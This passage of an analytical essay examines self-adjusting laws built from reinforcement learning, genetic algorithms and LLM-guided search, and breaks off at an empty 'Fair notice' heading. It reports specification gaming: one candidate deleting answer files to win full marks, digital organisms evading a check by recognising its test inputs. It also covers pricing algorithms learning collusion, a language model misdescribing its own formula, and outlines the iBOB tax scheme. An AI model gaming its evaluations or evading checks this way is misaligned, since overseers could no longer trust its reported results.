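In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Coglianese and Lehr wrote that a few US administrative agencies had begun to adopt machine learning. Five years later, Cuéllar and Huq cited a count of more than 150 predictive tools across more than 60 federal civilian agencies. The tools help find facts, write rules and detect violations. The count does not show how many of them update while in use, and nobody seems to have published a count that does.

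The well-documented cases suggest that public bodies mostly use models that change only when staff retrain them. Amsterdam's data scientists reweighted the training data for Smart Check, refitted the model and then piloted that version. This evidence is thin because cities that disclose their models may be unusually careful. Still, agencies have a practical reason to avoid models that update in use, because a bias test run on Monday may not describe the model that screens applicants on Friday. Even without continuous updating, Smart Check's results changed between testing and the pilot.

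### A pollution standard that learns

Reinforcement learning works from rewards, so it does not need labelled cases. The system observes the current situation, called the state, before it chooses each action, and its policy is the learned mapping from states to actions. The usual aim is to find the policy, written π, that gives the highest value of

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over all the ways events might turn out. The best policy is the one with the highest average total of discounted rewards.

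In the pollution standard that Cuéllar and Huq imagine, a legislature enacts the algorithm itself, which sets targets for factories partly from estimates of elasticity, meaning how strongly people respond to a change. They leave the technical details open, but one version might look like this:

- State: each plant's output and emissions, fuel prices and the season.
- Action: each plant's emissions cap for the next quarter.
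- Reward: a negative score for harm from pollution plus the weighted cost to industry.
- Policy: whatever relation between the state and the caps the system has learned.

The choice of γ can determine whether the system tightens the cap. Suppose a tighter cap lowers the reward by 2 this year, because factories must buy equipment, and raises it by 1 in every later year. If γ is 0.9 per year, the discounted later gains add up to 9, for a total of 7, and the system tightens the cap. If γ is 0.5, they add up to only 1, for a total of −1, and the system leaves the cap alone. Legislators could agree on the weight between health and industrial costs and still get the opposite of the result they expected, because an engineer chose a different γ.

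A standard like this could adjust to new technology or customers' changing habits faster and more cheaply than officials could amend a regulation. Cuéllar and Huq point out that a legislature can act only occasionally, so it would benefit from information that did not exist when it voted. If someone invented a cheap filter, a fixed cap might stay too lenient for years.

The manager of a cement works would receive a new emissions cap each quarter, with no way to look up the next one. Suppose she installs a $6 million filter that lasts ten years and can meet a cap of 40 tonnes but not one of 30. The system records that emissions fell with little loss of output. It may therefore estimate that cuts are cheap and set the next cap at 30. She would then have to buy a second filter, while competitors who had waited would buy only the better one.

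A large company might also manipulate what the system learns. Each time the cap fell, the company could idle a kiln for a few weeks and blame the cap. It would lose some profit, but the system would learn that strict caps reduce output. Cuéllar and Huq mention deliberate disruption of this general kind and mistakes in the reward among the ways such a standard could evolve badly. For example, a reward that counted only emissions from regulated plants would improve if production moved to unregulated ones. Cuéllar and Huq expect technical limits and public resistance to keep artificially intelligent regulation narrow for some time.

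### Experimenting on people who must obey

To learn whether another cap would work better, the system has to try it. In one simple method, the system uses the best cap found so far 90% of the time and picks one at random the other 10%. With 200 plants, about 20 would receive a random cap each quarter.

Exploration on a shopping site may show a customer a less useful advertisement, but when a system explores by varying legal caps, a manager may pay a fine for exceeding a cap that the system rated as probably worse than another. Two identical plants could have different caps only because the system was set up to collect data on both. Experimenting only with lenient caps would spare the managers but expose the people who live downwind to more pollution.

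Governments already run trials of public policy, and these usually have an end date and a person who approved them. Pentland and Mahari would hold pilots only in communities that consent. A reinforcement-learning standard, by contrast, might keep experimenting for as long as it was in force. Waiving fines for breaking caps set at random would seem fairer, but the system would then learn how firms behave under a cap that nobody enforces.

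Small steps within a narrow range would reduce the harm but would slow learning. The other option is to explore in a simulation. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) gives the ethical questions and practical limits of real-world experiments as one reason for simulating tax policy. Its simulated taxpayers faced highly random tax rates early in training so that they would learn to respond to almost any schedule. Training used about a billion samples of simulated experience, whereas a real country gains only one tax year of experience annually.

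### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (2020) introduced the method, and Zheng and colleagues gave a fuller account a year later. Both the taxpayers and the government are trained by reinforcement learning. In the main simulation, four or ten simulated taxpayers gather wood and stone, trade and build houses on a small map. They differ in building skill, and each is rewarded for having more money and doing less work. The government, called the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every simulated year and divides the revenue equally among the taxpayers. It has data on their trades but not on their skills.

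The researchers tried two objectives for the planner. One was average utility with extra weight on people with low incomes, and the other was equality multiplied by productivity. They compared the learned taxes with no tax, a stylised US federal schedule and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax.

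In a simple economy where everyone makes one decision, the planner learned almost the same rates as Saez's formula, which is optimal there. In the larger simulation with four people, it beat the formula by over 8% on weighted utility and over 12% on equality times productivity. With ten people, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The comparison was fairly favorable to Saez's formula because Zheng and colleagues used the elasticity that made it perform best, about 3, instead of the roughly 0.87 they got from an ordinary regression.

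The learned tax schedule in the four-person economy set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates on incomes below and above that range, so it was neither progressive nor regressive. The researchers concluded that they had no intuitive explanation for the schedules because the economies were so complex.

High earners exploited the learned taxes by moving income between years. For example, an invented schedule taxes the first 40 coins at 10%, the next 120 at 60%, and anything above 160 at 10%. Someone who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 152 coins in total, but someone who earns 40 in one year and 280 in the next pays 92. The researchers did not see this behaviour under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income. The planner's taxes scored higher despite the avoidance, but a legislature might not want a law that rewards people for working in bursts.

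The ranking of the older schedules also changed with the objective. Saez's schedule always beat the US one on weighted utility, but the US schedule often won on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the welfare ranking depends on people not responding in ways the simulation left out, such as emigrating or hiding their income. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready for use in real policy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also declined to endorse its learned policies for actual policymaking.

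### Language models as taxpayers

Newer simulations replace the specially trained taxpayers with large language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave up to 100 simulated workers short biographies based on US census statistics. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who regarded higher taxes as a punishment for success. Each worker chose how many hours to work, and another language model acted as the planner. The models' prompts included records of earlier choices and results, and instructions to explore or to exploit what had worked, while their parameters stayed fixed.

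With both instructions, the planner reached 84.9% of the best welfare score. Without the instruction to explore, it reached 77.9%, and without the instruction to exploit, 63.0%. The length of the tax year also mattered. When the planner could change taxes every eight steps, it reached 62.3% of the best score, because workers had not finished adjusting to the last change. With 128 steps between changes, it reached 90%. A real self-adjusting law would face the same problem if it changed faster than people could respond, because its adjustments would be based on behaviour that was still changing.

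Karten and colleagues state in their summary that the planner improved on Saez's solutions, but in their direct comparison a Saez-style schedule did better. It raised the welfare score by 114% relative to the US schedule, while the planner's taxes raised it by 93%. The two methods were not independent, because the Saez-style search started from the planner's answer. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner outperformed Saez's formula and had the best social outcome of four tax systems in its simulation.

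Karten and colleagues also let workers vote for a new planner each year. In a society of three, two workers formed a majority against the third without being programmed to. They kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

*Economic World Model* (2026) shows how much these results depend on the objective. When its language-model planner was set to maximise welfare, it made income taxes higher and more progressive. Welfare rose by 34.40% by the final year, but hours worked fell by 12.39% and GDP by 11.11%. When the goal was a larger pension fund, the planner raised the average contribution rate from 9.4% to 17.5%, the fund's balance grew by 87.11%, and GDP fell by 2.47%. A legislature might accept either trade-off, but the planner had no incentive to protect GDP unless the objective included it.

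Simulated taxpayers may also not respond like real ones. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) observes that most work of this kind is not calibrated against observed behaviour. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which language models' answers matched the averages of human surveys but varied too little, and were unstable when the prompt changed. Too little variation is a serious fault in a tax simulation, because a few unusually mobile or wealthy people can determine how much revenue a high rate raises. Unstable answers would be harder to defend in a parliament, because a programmer might change the tax rate by rewording the entrepreneur's biography.

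## Rules found by genetic algorithms

Like reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm works from scores, but it handles a whole group of complete rules at once, called a population.

### One generation by hand

Suppose a tax office wants a rule for choosing which company returns to audit. It writes each candidate rule as a string of six digits, one for each warning sign. A 1 means the sign triggers an audit, and a 0 means it doesn't. All the figures in this example are invented.

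| Digit | Warning sign | Audits a year | Tax recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large loss on a sale | 400 | $7 million |
| 2 | Deal between linked companies | 500 | $8 million |
| 3 | Payment by promissory note | 300 | $5 million |
| 4 | Mostly cash income | 600 | $9 million |
| 5 | Late return | 200 | $2 million |
| 6 | Sudden fall in income | 300 | $4 million |

The office has staff for 1,000 audits a year. A rule's score is the tax it recovers, in millions of dollars, or zero if it calls for more than 1,000 audits. To keep the sums simple, no return shows more than one sign. The algorithm starts with four random strings:

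| Rule | Signs that trigger an audit | Audits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101000 | 1 and 3 | 700 | 12 |
| 000101 | 4 and 6 | 900 | 13 |
| 010010 | 2 and 5 | 700 | 10 |
| 011100 | 2, 3 and 4 | 1,400 | 0 |

Selection comes next. In this simple version, the two best rules become parents and the other two drop out. (Many versions add some chance, so that a weaker rule occasionally survives.)

Crossover then cuts both parents at the same random place and swaps the ends. A cut after the fourth digit splits them into 1010|00 and 0001|01, which recombine as 101001 and 000100. Mutation occasionally flips a random digit. Here it flips the third digit of the second child, changing 000100 to 001100.

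The first child needs exactly 1,000 audits and scores 16. The second needs 900 and scores 14. The two children and their parents form the next generation, whose average score is 13.75, up from 8.75. The algorithm repeats these steps until the scores stop rising or the computing budget runs out. A cut after the third digit would have produced 101101, which needs 1,600 audits and scores zero. Much of the progress in any one generation is therefore due to luck.

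### How this differs from adjusting one rule

An official who improved the audit rule one digit at a time, much as a toll formula moves one number up or down, could easily get stuck at 110000, which scores 15. Dropping either sign loses money, and adding any other sign takes the office over 1,000 audits. The rule 100100 scores 16, but reaching it from 110000 means changing two digits at once. Crossover can make such changes, and it can produce combinations that nobody in the tax office had proposed.

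With six signs there are 64 possible rules, so a computer could try them all. With 40 signs there are about 1.1 trillion, and testing each in a one-second simulation would take about 35,000 years. A genetic algorithm tests a tiny fraction of them, and which ones it tests depends on chance. Once the rules in a population are nearly identical, crossover produces few new ones, so in the six-sign case one run might finish at 110000 and another at 101001.

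Two rules can also tie, as 101001 and 100100 do with 16, the highest score possible here. Under the first, the office audits a company whose income suddenly fell, but not a restaurant that takes mostly cash. Under the second, it audits the restaurant. The score gives no reason to prefer either rule. If the restaurant's owner asked why the office had chosen the second, the best explanation might be the random numbers used to start the run.

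### Tax schemes and audit rules that evolve together

Tax advisers adapt when audit rules change, but in the example companies carry on as before. After US authorities disallowed a shelter called BOSS, promoters sold a variant known as Son of BOSS, which the new audit procedures missed.

Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, simulated the contest between tax evaders and auditors by evolving a population of tax schemes against a population of audit rules. Their system was called STEALTH (Simulating Tax Evasion and Law Through Heuristics). The project dealt with partnerships, which pay no income tax themselves and pass their gains and losses to their owners. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, taxpayers used partnerships and similar entities to underreport more than $91 billion of income a year between 2006 and 2009.

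The experiments centred on a known tax scheme called iBOB, in which each transaction looks compliant on its own. In the model, a Mr Jones indirectly owns 99% of a partnership that holds a hotel worth $200. Tax is due on the difference between the sale price and the hotel's "basis", roughly the amount the owners have invested in it. Jones's share of the price would be $198 and his share of the basis is $119, so an ordinary sale would give him a taxable gain of $79. Before the sale, a family trust that he controls buys the partnership share with a $198 promissory note that it does not intend to pay. A tax election then lets the trust raise its share of the basis to $198, which eliminates the taxable gain.

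STEALTH stores a scheme as a list of whole numbers. A grammar turns the list into transactions by using each number to choose from a menu. For example, if the menu has five possible parties and the next number is 11, dividing 11 by five leaves a remainder of 1, which selects the second party. The software checks whether each transaction is feasible under a simplified version of the tax code, carries it out and calculates the tax.

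An audit rule in STEALTH is a set of weights that add up to one. Each weight says how suspicious a type of event is, such as swapping property for a promissory note. Adding up the weights of the events in a scheme gives its audit score, *s*, which stands for the likelihood of an audit. The two sides have opposite objectives:

scheme's score = deductible loss × (1 − *s*)

audit rule's score = −deductible loss × (1 − *s*)

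A scheme with a deductible loss of 80 and an audit score of 0.25 therefore earns 60, and the audit rule applied to it earns −60.

Hemberg and colleagues ran each of the three main experiments 100 times, with 100 schemes and 100 audit rules evolving for 100 generations. In the first experiment, none of the audit weights covered the iBOB scheme. The search found it in 34% of runs, and once it appeared, it spread through the population. Other runs settled on schemes that the audit rules could catch, or kept switching from one suspicious scheme to another. The researchers expected most runs to find iBOB if given more generations.

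In the second experiment, the audit rules had a weight for iBOB, and the schemes never gained an advantage. In the third, the software always set the lowest audit weight to zero, so every audit rule had a blind spot. The schemes and audit rules then kept adapting to each other indefinitely. New schemes that exploited the blind spot spread quickly, and the audit rules caught up more slowly.

Hemberg and colleagues thought this lag mirrored real audits, but they had no audit records to compare it with, and they had added the blind spot to produce the cycles. STEALTH used no taxpayer data, and the researchers left testing its schemes against tax returns for later work. They also made the search easier by limiting it to five parties and a few assets, which included everything iBOB needs. Rediscovering a known scheme under those conditions shows that the method can work, but provides little evidence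 about whether it would find an unknown one in the full tax code.

A legislature would most likely use a genetic algorithm to search its own draft for loopholes before enacting it. Someone would first have to translate the draft, and every other law that affects the result, into code. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) notes that if all legal authorities on tax were perfectly translated, finding tax strategies would only require running a simulation. Because those authorities are written in ordinary language, the paper instead uses a language model to predict the strategy directly, with no explicit search.

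### High scores for the wrong reason

Both populations in STEALTH exploit whatever the scoring formula leaves out. Researchers who use evolutionary search often meet this problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results.

In one account, researchers gave GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. They scored each repair by the number of tests it passed, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, researchers scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and every other candidate full marks.

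In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. A good controller would stop the aircraft without putting too much force on the cable or the pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer's memory to hold, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulation scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

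The case most relevant to testing a law before launch comes from Charles Ofria, who was studying small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and the survivors were programs that stopped copying when they received those inputs. Ofria randomised the inputs, but some programs still passed by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their copying. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent. This required no planning by the programs, because the test deleted the fast copiers it could detect and left the others to multiply.

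A collection of surprises can't be used to estimate how often searches go wrong, because the organisers chose the best stories from 90 submissions. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. This is an extreme form of Goodhart's law in which a search program, rather than people, exploits the measure. The researchers noticed these failures because an empty list is obviously not the sorted list they wanted. A flaw in the tax office's score might be harder to spot. If companies without good accountants settle quickly, a score based on tax recovered could favour signs that identify those companies, and the annual results would look excellent.

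### Evolution guided by language models

Since 2025, much of the interest in evolutionary search has moved to systems in which a large language model alters the candidate solutions. The best known, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), keeps a population of computer programs and shows some of the better ones to a language model, which writes altered versions. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best go into the next round. One of the resulting programs schedules work in Google's data centres and, according to the company, recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

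Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They explain that the language model makes informed edits to working code, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm changes characters at random. In the audit example, a language model could write "audit a large loss only if the buyer is a linked company", a rule that no six-digit string can express. The search can therefore go well beyond the options its designers listed, and people can still read the result.

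A person still normally supplies the evaluator, and Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of evaluator greatly affected the quality of the results. They also note that randomness in the process may make a run harder to reproduce. A mathematician can check a proposed solution no matter how the program found it, but there is no comparable way to check that an audit rule is fair.

Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google's cloud customers, and Google made it generally available in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists uses in DNA sequencing, power grids, chip design and delivery routes, but none in law or public policy. No government is known to use a genetic algorithm, with or without a language model, to set binding rules, but governments don't always publish their methods, so one could be doing so unreported.

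Researchers have begun to try the method on rules of this kind, though some of the work is only loosely related to legislation. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) evolves norms for groups of simulated agents, and the rules in *When Rules Learn* (2026) rewrite search queries for finding court cases.

The closest case concerns participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, evolved formulas for choosing the winning projects and tested them on records of real votes in North America and Europe. The score rewarded total satisfaction and penalised any formula that treated groups of like-minded voters too unfairly. One of the evolved formulas ranks projects by

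√(share of voters who approve) ÷ (1 + cost ÷ budget)

and funds them in that order while money remains. Suppose 64% of voters approve a library that would take 80% of the budget, and 36% approve a playground that would take 25%. The library scores 0.44 and the playground 0.48, so the city builds the playground and can no longer afford the library. The usual method, which ranks projects by approvals alone, would build the library.

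The language model also described this formula as a "geometric mean approach" that combines approval with cost. But the code takes the square root of only the approvals, so it doesn't calculate a geometric mean. If the square root covered the whole expression, the library would win by 0.60 to 0.54. A councillor who voted on the description could therefore be voting for a different result from the one the code gives.

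In votes with at least 1,000 participants, the evolved formulas reached 81.4% of the highest possible total satisfaction, measured by the money spent on projects that each voter approved. The best established method designed for fairness reached 79.7%, but scored slightly higher on the researchers' measure of fairness, at 0.927 against 0.901. The results come from old ballots, so they can't show whether residents would vote differently once they knew the formula.

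Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, evolved payment and incentive rules for a simulated hospital. Staff could respond by "up-coding", or recording patients as more serious cases than they are to charge more. When the score counted only profit, the search raised the up-coding rate from 0.758 to 0.807. With a mixed score that also penalised unsafe or distorted care, the final program had no up-coding, rejected half as many patients as the profit-seeking baseline and kept about 75% of its funds. But the best of the researchers' starting programs already had no up-coding and almost the same funds, so the search mainly reduced rejections. Without a varied set of starting programs, the search did not find a comparable result.

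Tighter audits in the same simulator reduced up-coding but more than doubled the tendency to favour simple cases. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their rules would work in a real hospital. The search could also change some settings that governed how the simulated staff responded, so part of the improvement may have come from more cooperative staff instead of better payment rules.

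## How far legislators and citizens can predict the outputs

Whether anyone can predict a self-adjusting rule depends on what they want to know. A driver wants to know a single decision, such as this morning's speed limit. A legislator mostly wants to know the average result, such as the number of accidents over a year. An ambulance service may need to know what the system will do in a new situation, such as a flood when the system's data has never included one. A haulage firm about to buy ten trucks wants to know what the rule will look like in five years, after the system has changed. Some of these can be predicted well even when others can't.

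If a tax office picks 2% of 100,000 returns for audit by lottery, anyone can predict that it will audit 2,000 returns, but not whether a particular return will be among them. On Interstate 66, software calculated a definite toll every six minutes, yet lawmakers were badly wrong about how high the tolls would go.

| System | Single decision | Average result | New situation | Future version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
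| Fixed limit of 80 km/h | Read the sign | Estimate from past accidents | Still 80, sensible or not | 80 until an amendment |
| Published toll formula | Recompute it from the traffic count | Depends on how drivers respond | Recompute it, though the toll may be absurd | Same formula, unknown tolls |
| Frozen model | Run the model | Estimate from a pilot, if the population stays similar | Run the model, but earlier tests say little about its errors | Same until staff replace it |
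| Model that updates in use | Run today's version | Estimate, but only for a short time | Run today's version, with the same doubt about errors | Unknown, within any fixed limits |

"Run the model" is an answer only for people who have the model and the right inputs. Most citizens and legislators have neither.

### Secrecy, skill and complexity

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. These forms call for different remedies. One is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. Reviewers of the Bristol police model could not find its source code, and publishing it would have helped them.

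Another source of opacity is technical illiteracy. People who can't read code can't understand a program even when it is published. A plain-language summary helps only if it is accurate, and the one that came with the evolved budgeting formula was not. The remedy is training, or an independent expert who works for the legislature.

The remaining form comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates, and even an expert with full access may be unable to overcome it. Amsterdam's Smart Check used 15 characteristics. If each had only two possible values, there would be 32,768 kinds of applicant. With 30 such characteristics there would be more than a billion, and a printed list of every result, 50 to a page, would fill about 21 million pages. A legislator with the list could look up any single case, but she couldn't fully describe whom the model treats harshly in a sentence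 short enough to use in a debate.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model can also give a confident-looking number in conditions it has no data about. Imagine a road authority whose records cover rainfall of up to 10 mm an hour, and whose model has learned this relation:

accidents a month = 10 + 0.5 × rainfall

In a storm of 40 mm an hour, the model predicts a rate of 30 accidents a month. The real rate might be near zero because everyone stayed at home, or far higher because the road flooded. Another ten years of data from ordinary weather would make the model more accurate on ordinary days, but would not show how many accidents happen in such a storm.

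Software can easily flag a rainfall figure outside the recorded range, but an unusual combination of ordinary values is harder to catch because each value looks normal by itself.

### When adaptive systems meet each other

Testing a system alone may reveal little about how it behaves next to another one. For example, two roads between the same towns might each use the earlier toll formula with a gain of 0.0075. When both tolls are $5, each road carries 2,000 vehicles an hour. Raising one road's toll by $1 removes 200 vehicles an hour from it, 100 of which switch to the other. If only one road adjusts its toll, the gap from $5 halves every week, so each formula would pass a test on its own.

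Now suppose both authorities adjust their tolls, starting from $6 and $4. The more expensive road has 1,700 vehicles and the cheaper one 2,300, so the tolls change to $3.75 and $6.25. A week later they are about $6.56 and $3.44. Although nothing in either formula is secret or learned, the swings grow by 25% a week because each authority's correction sends traffic to the other road.

Learning systems are also harder to predict because their strategies depend on the partners they trained with. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than competition would normally allow, and this result held when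 costs, demand and the number of sellers changed. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude. When one undercut the other, prices stayed low for a time as a punishment and then gradually rose again.

A replication confirms the high prices but casts doubt on that explanation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) found that undercutting for a single period was indeed unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible deviation, calculated from the partner's frozen strategy, raised profit by 17.5% on average, so the punishment was too weak to deter a seller that knew its best move. High prices persisted because neither program tried that move. When the researchers froze the programs and paired them across separate runs, coordination fell by 80%. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites an earlier finding that collusion gave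 way to competitive prices when programs faced opponents from outside their training. A regulator who had watched one pair for a year could therefore predict that pair's prices quite well but be wrong about another pair's.

High prices do not even require learned threats. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) gets them from much simpler software, which estimates demand and then picks the price that looks most profitable. An invented example shows one way this could happen. Two firms have no costs, and each sells

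100 − 20 × its own price + 15 × its rival's price

Two competing firms would each charge $4, and a cartel would charge $10. Suppose each firm's software ignores the rival's price, and the two prices happen to rise and fall together. Each extra dollar then seems to lose only 5 sales instead of 20, so the software calculates that the best price is $10. A firm that alone cut its price to $8 would earn $720 instead of $500, but the software has no data on what happens when only one price changes.

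Small design choices in an algorithm can reverse its outcome. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes work by Asker and colleagues in which Q-learning with full feedback led to competitive prices, while a version with partial feedback and a mistaken statistical model led to high prices. A legislator would be unlikely to notice that design difference in a technical annex.

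Simulated markets may exaggerate the danger of collusion. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about a million steps to settle, which is 114 years if prices change hourly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster, though only in some runs. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations. In places with two competing sellers, margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. Most of this research covers markets with two sellers, and theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion gets harder with more sellers.

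A self-adjusting law would interact with such software whenever the firms it regulated used it. Testing the law on simulated firms with fixed behavior would miss this interaction. The AI Economist partly avoided the problem by training its simulated taxpayers and planner together, but the researchers still designed those taxpayers.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "never sets a limit above 100 km/h". Rice proved that no single procedure can take every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has the property. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can predict a complex program, but that is a broader claim than the one Rice proved.

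Suppose such a checker existed for speed limits. Take any program P, and write a new program that first runs P and then sets a limit of 120 km/h. The new program breaks the 100 km/h ceiling if P finishes, and never sets a limit if P runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

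The words "every possible program" matter because a legislature needs to check only one program, and it can insist on one that is easy to check. If the program's last step replaces any number above 100 with 100 and any number below 70 with 70, a reader can quickly prove that every limit the program sets lies between 70 and 100. The proof also covers future versions, provided that the learning part can't alter the last step.

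Other properties can be checked in principle, but doing so would take too much computation. A program that reads 20 sensors, each with 100 possible values, has 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, and no computer could try them all, so testers have to sample. If *n* random tests produce no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean tests suggest a rate below one in 1,000. At that rate, a network that set 1,000 speed limits an hour could still make a bad decision every hour. The estimate also holds only while conditions resemble those in the tests, so it doesn't apply to the storm.

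### Whether people can predict a model

Even a simple model open to inspection may be hard for people to use. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in all. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model with either two or eight inputs, and either could read its formula or saw only its predictions. A further group had no model. All the versions gave the same rounded predictions for ten ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

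People who could read the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its advice more closely than others did, although following it would have improved their estimates.

The experiment ended with two odd apartments, one of them an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than it would have with one bathroom. People who could read the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

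Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing a model's formula overloaded people with information. People shown all eight inputs and their weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. In the last experiment, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of being able to read the formula. For a self-adjusting law, a warning that current conditions are unusual might therefore help officials more than publishing every weight.

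More recent experiments suggest that explanations help some people and leave others close to guessing. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 graduates to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to a wavy line. Highlighting marked the part of the line that supposedly determined the answer. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it. The researchers controlled how much of the highlighting fell in the right place:

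| Highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The averages don't show how much people differed. With perfect highlighting, some predicted very well and others did barely better than chance. Only 14 of the 51 people in that group could describe the pattern that determined the answer. When 70% or less of the highlighting was in the right place, nobody got more than three-quarters of the predictions right. The accuracy of explanations of real models is unknown, so a citizen would not know which row of the table applied to her.

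Citizens often want to know what they could change to get a different answer, and that seems to be harder than predicting the answer. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people on a small neural network that sorted wines or mushrooms by six characteristics. People who could see a decision tree correctly predicted 74.8% of the wine results and 78.7% of the mushroom results. Without the tree, both figures fell to 63.9%. When participants had to change one characteristic of a wine to switch the model's answer, those who had learned from weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and those who had learned from a tree 26.8%. The researchers had excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the public would probably do worse.

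An explanation can also make people more confident without making them much better at predicting. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer variations on a question. They predicted 61.4% correctly without the model's explanation of its original answer and 63.4% with it, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy is very small for a group of this size, though Hong and Roth regard it as evidence that explanations help. A legislator with a fluent explanation of a draft law could feel much better informed but predict its effects only slightly better.

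None of these experiments involved legislators or rules that participants had to live under. People with money at stake would try harder and could hire experts, but the regulated systems would be more complex than a two-input formula.

### How predictable human officials are

Human officials are sometimes no easier to predict, and where that is so, these results count for less. In Partridge and Eldridge's *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), 50 US federal judges received identical case files. For one extortion case, the proposed sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one immigration judge and an 88% chance with another in the same court.

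Benefit officials also differ in how they decide claims. Maestas, Mullen and Strand estimated in 2013 that for about 23% of applicants for US disability insurance, the initial decision could depend on which examiner got the file.

A frozen model gives identical files identical scores, so it removes this kind of luck. But it also repeats any mistake in every similar case, so a threshold that is too harsh affects the whole country rather than the people in one judge's courtroom. People may also find a judge easier to predict in an unfamiliar situation. A driver speeding away from a wildfire can guess that a court will be lenient, because she and the judge know roughly the same things about fires.

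Defenders of adaptive law can also point out that courts already change the law without a vote in the legislature. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that judges have applied general rules on fraud, contracts and harm to one new technology after another. Dickinson wants courts to keep adapting the law gradually, case by case, because he thinks statutes aimed at particular technologies become outdated and help large incumbents. His argument shows that a statute's effect was never completely fixed on the day of the vote, but it only partly supports rules that change every hour, because he puts a high value on stable law.

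*Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026), a University of Cambridge working paper, cites Reuben Binns's point that one new precedent can overrule old ones, while one new data point only adds to a machine-learning model. If a Dutch court had held that a certain kind of applicant did not merit investigation, the ruling could have protected all such applicants at once. Adding one such applicant's file to Smart Check's 3,400 training cases might have changed nobody's result. A court also gives reasons, which lawyers can use to predict the next case.

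### Fair notice

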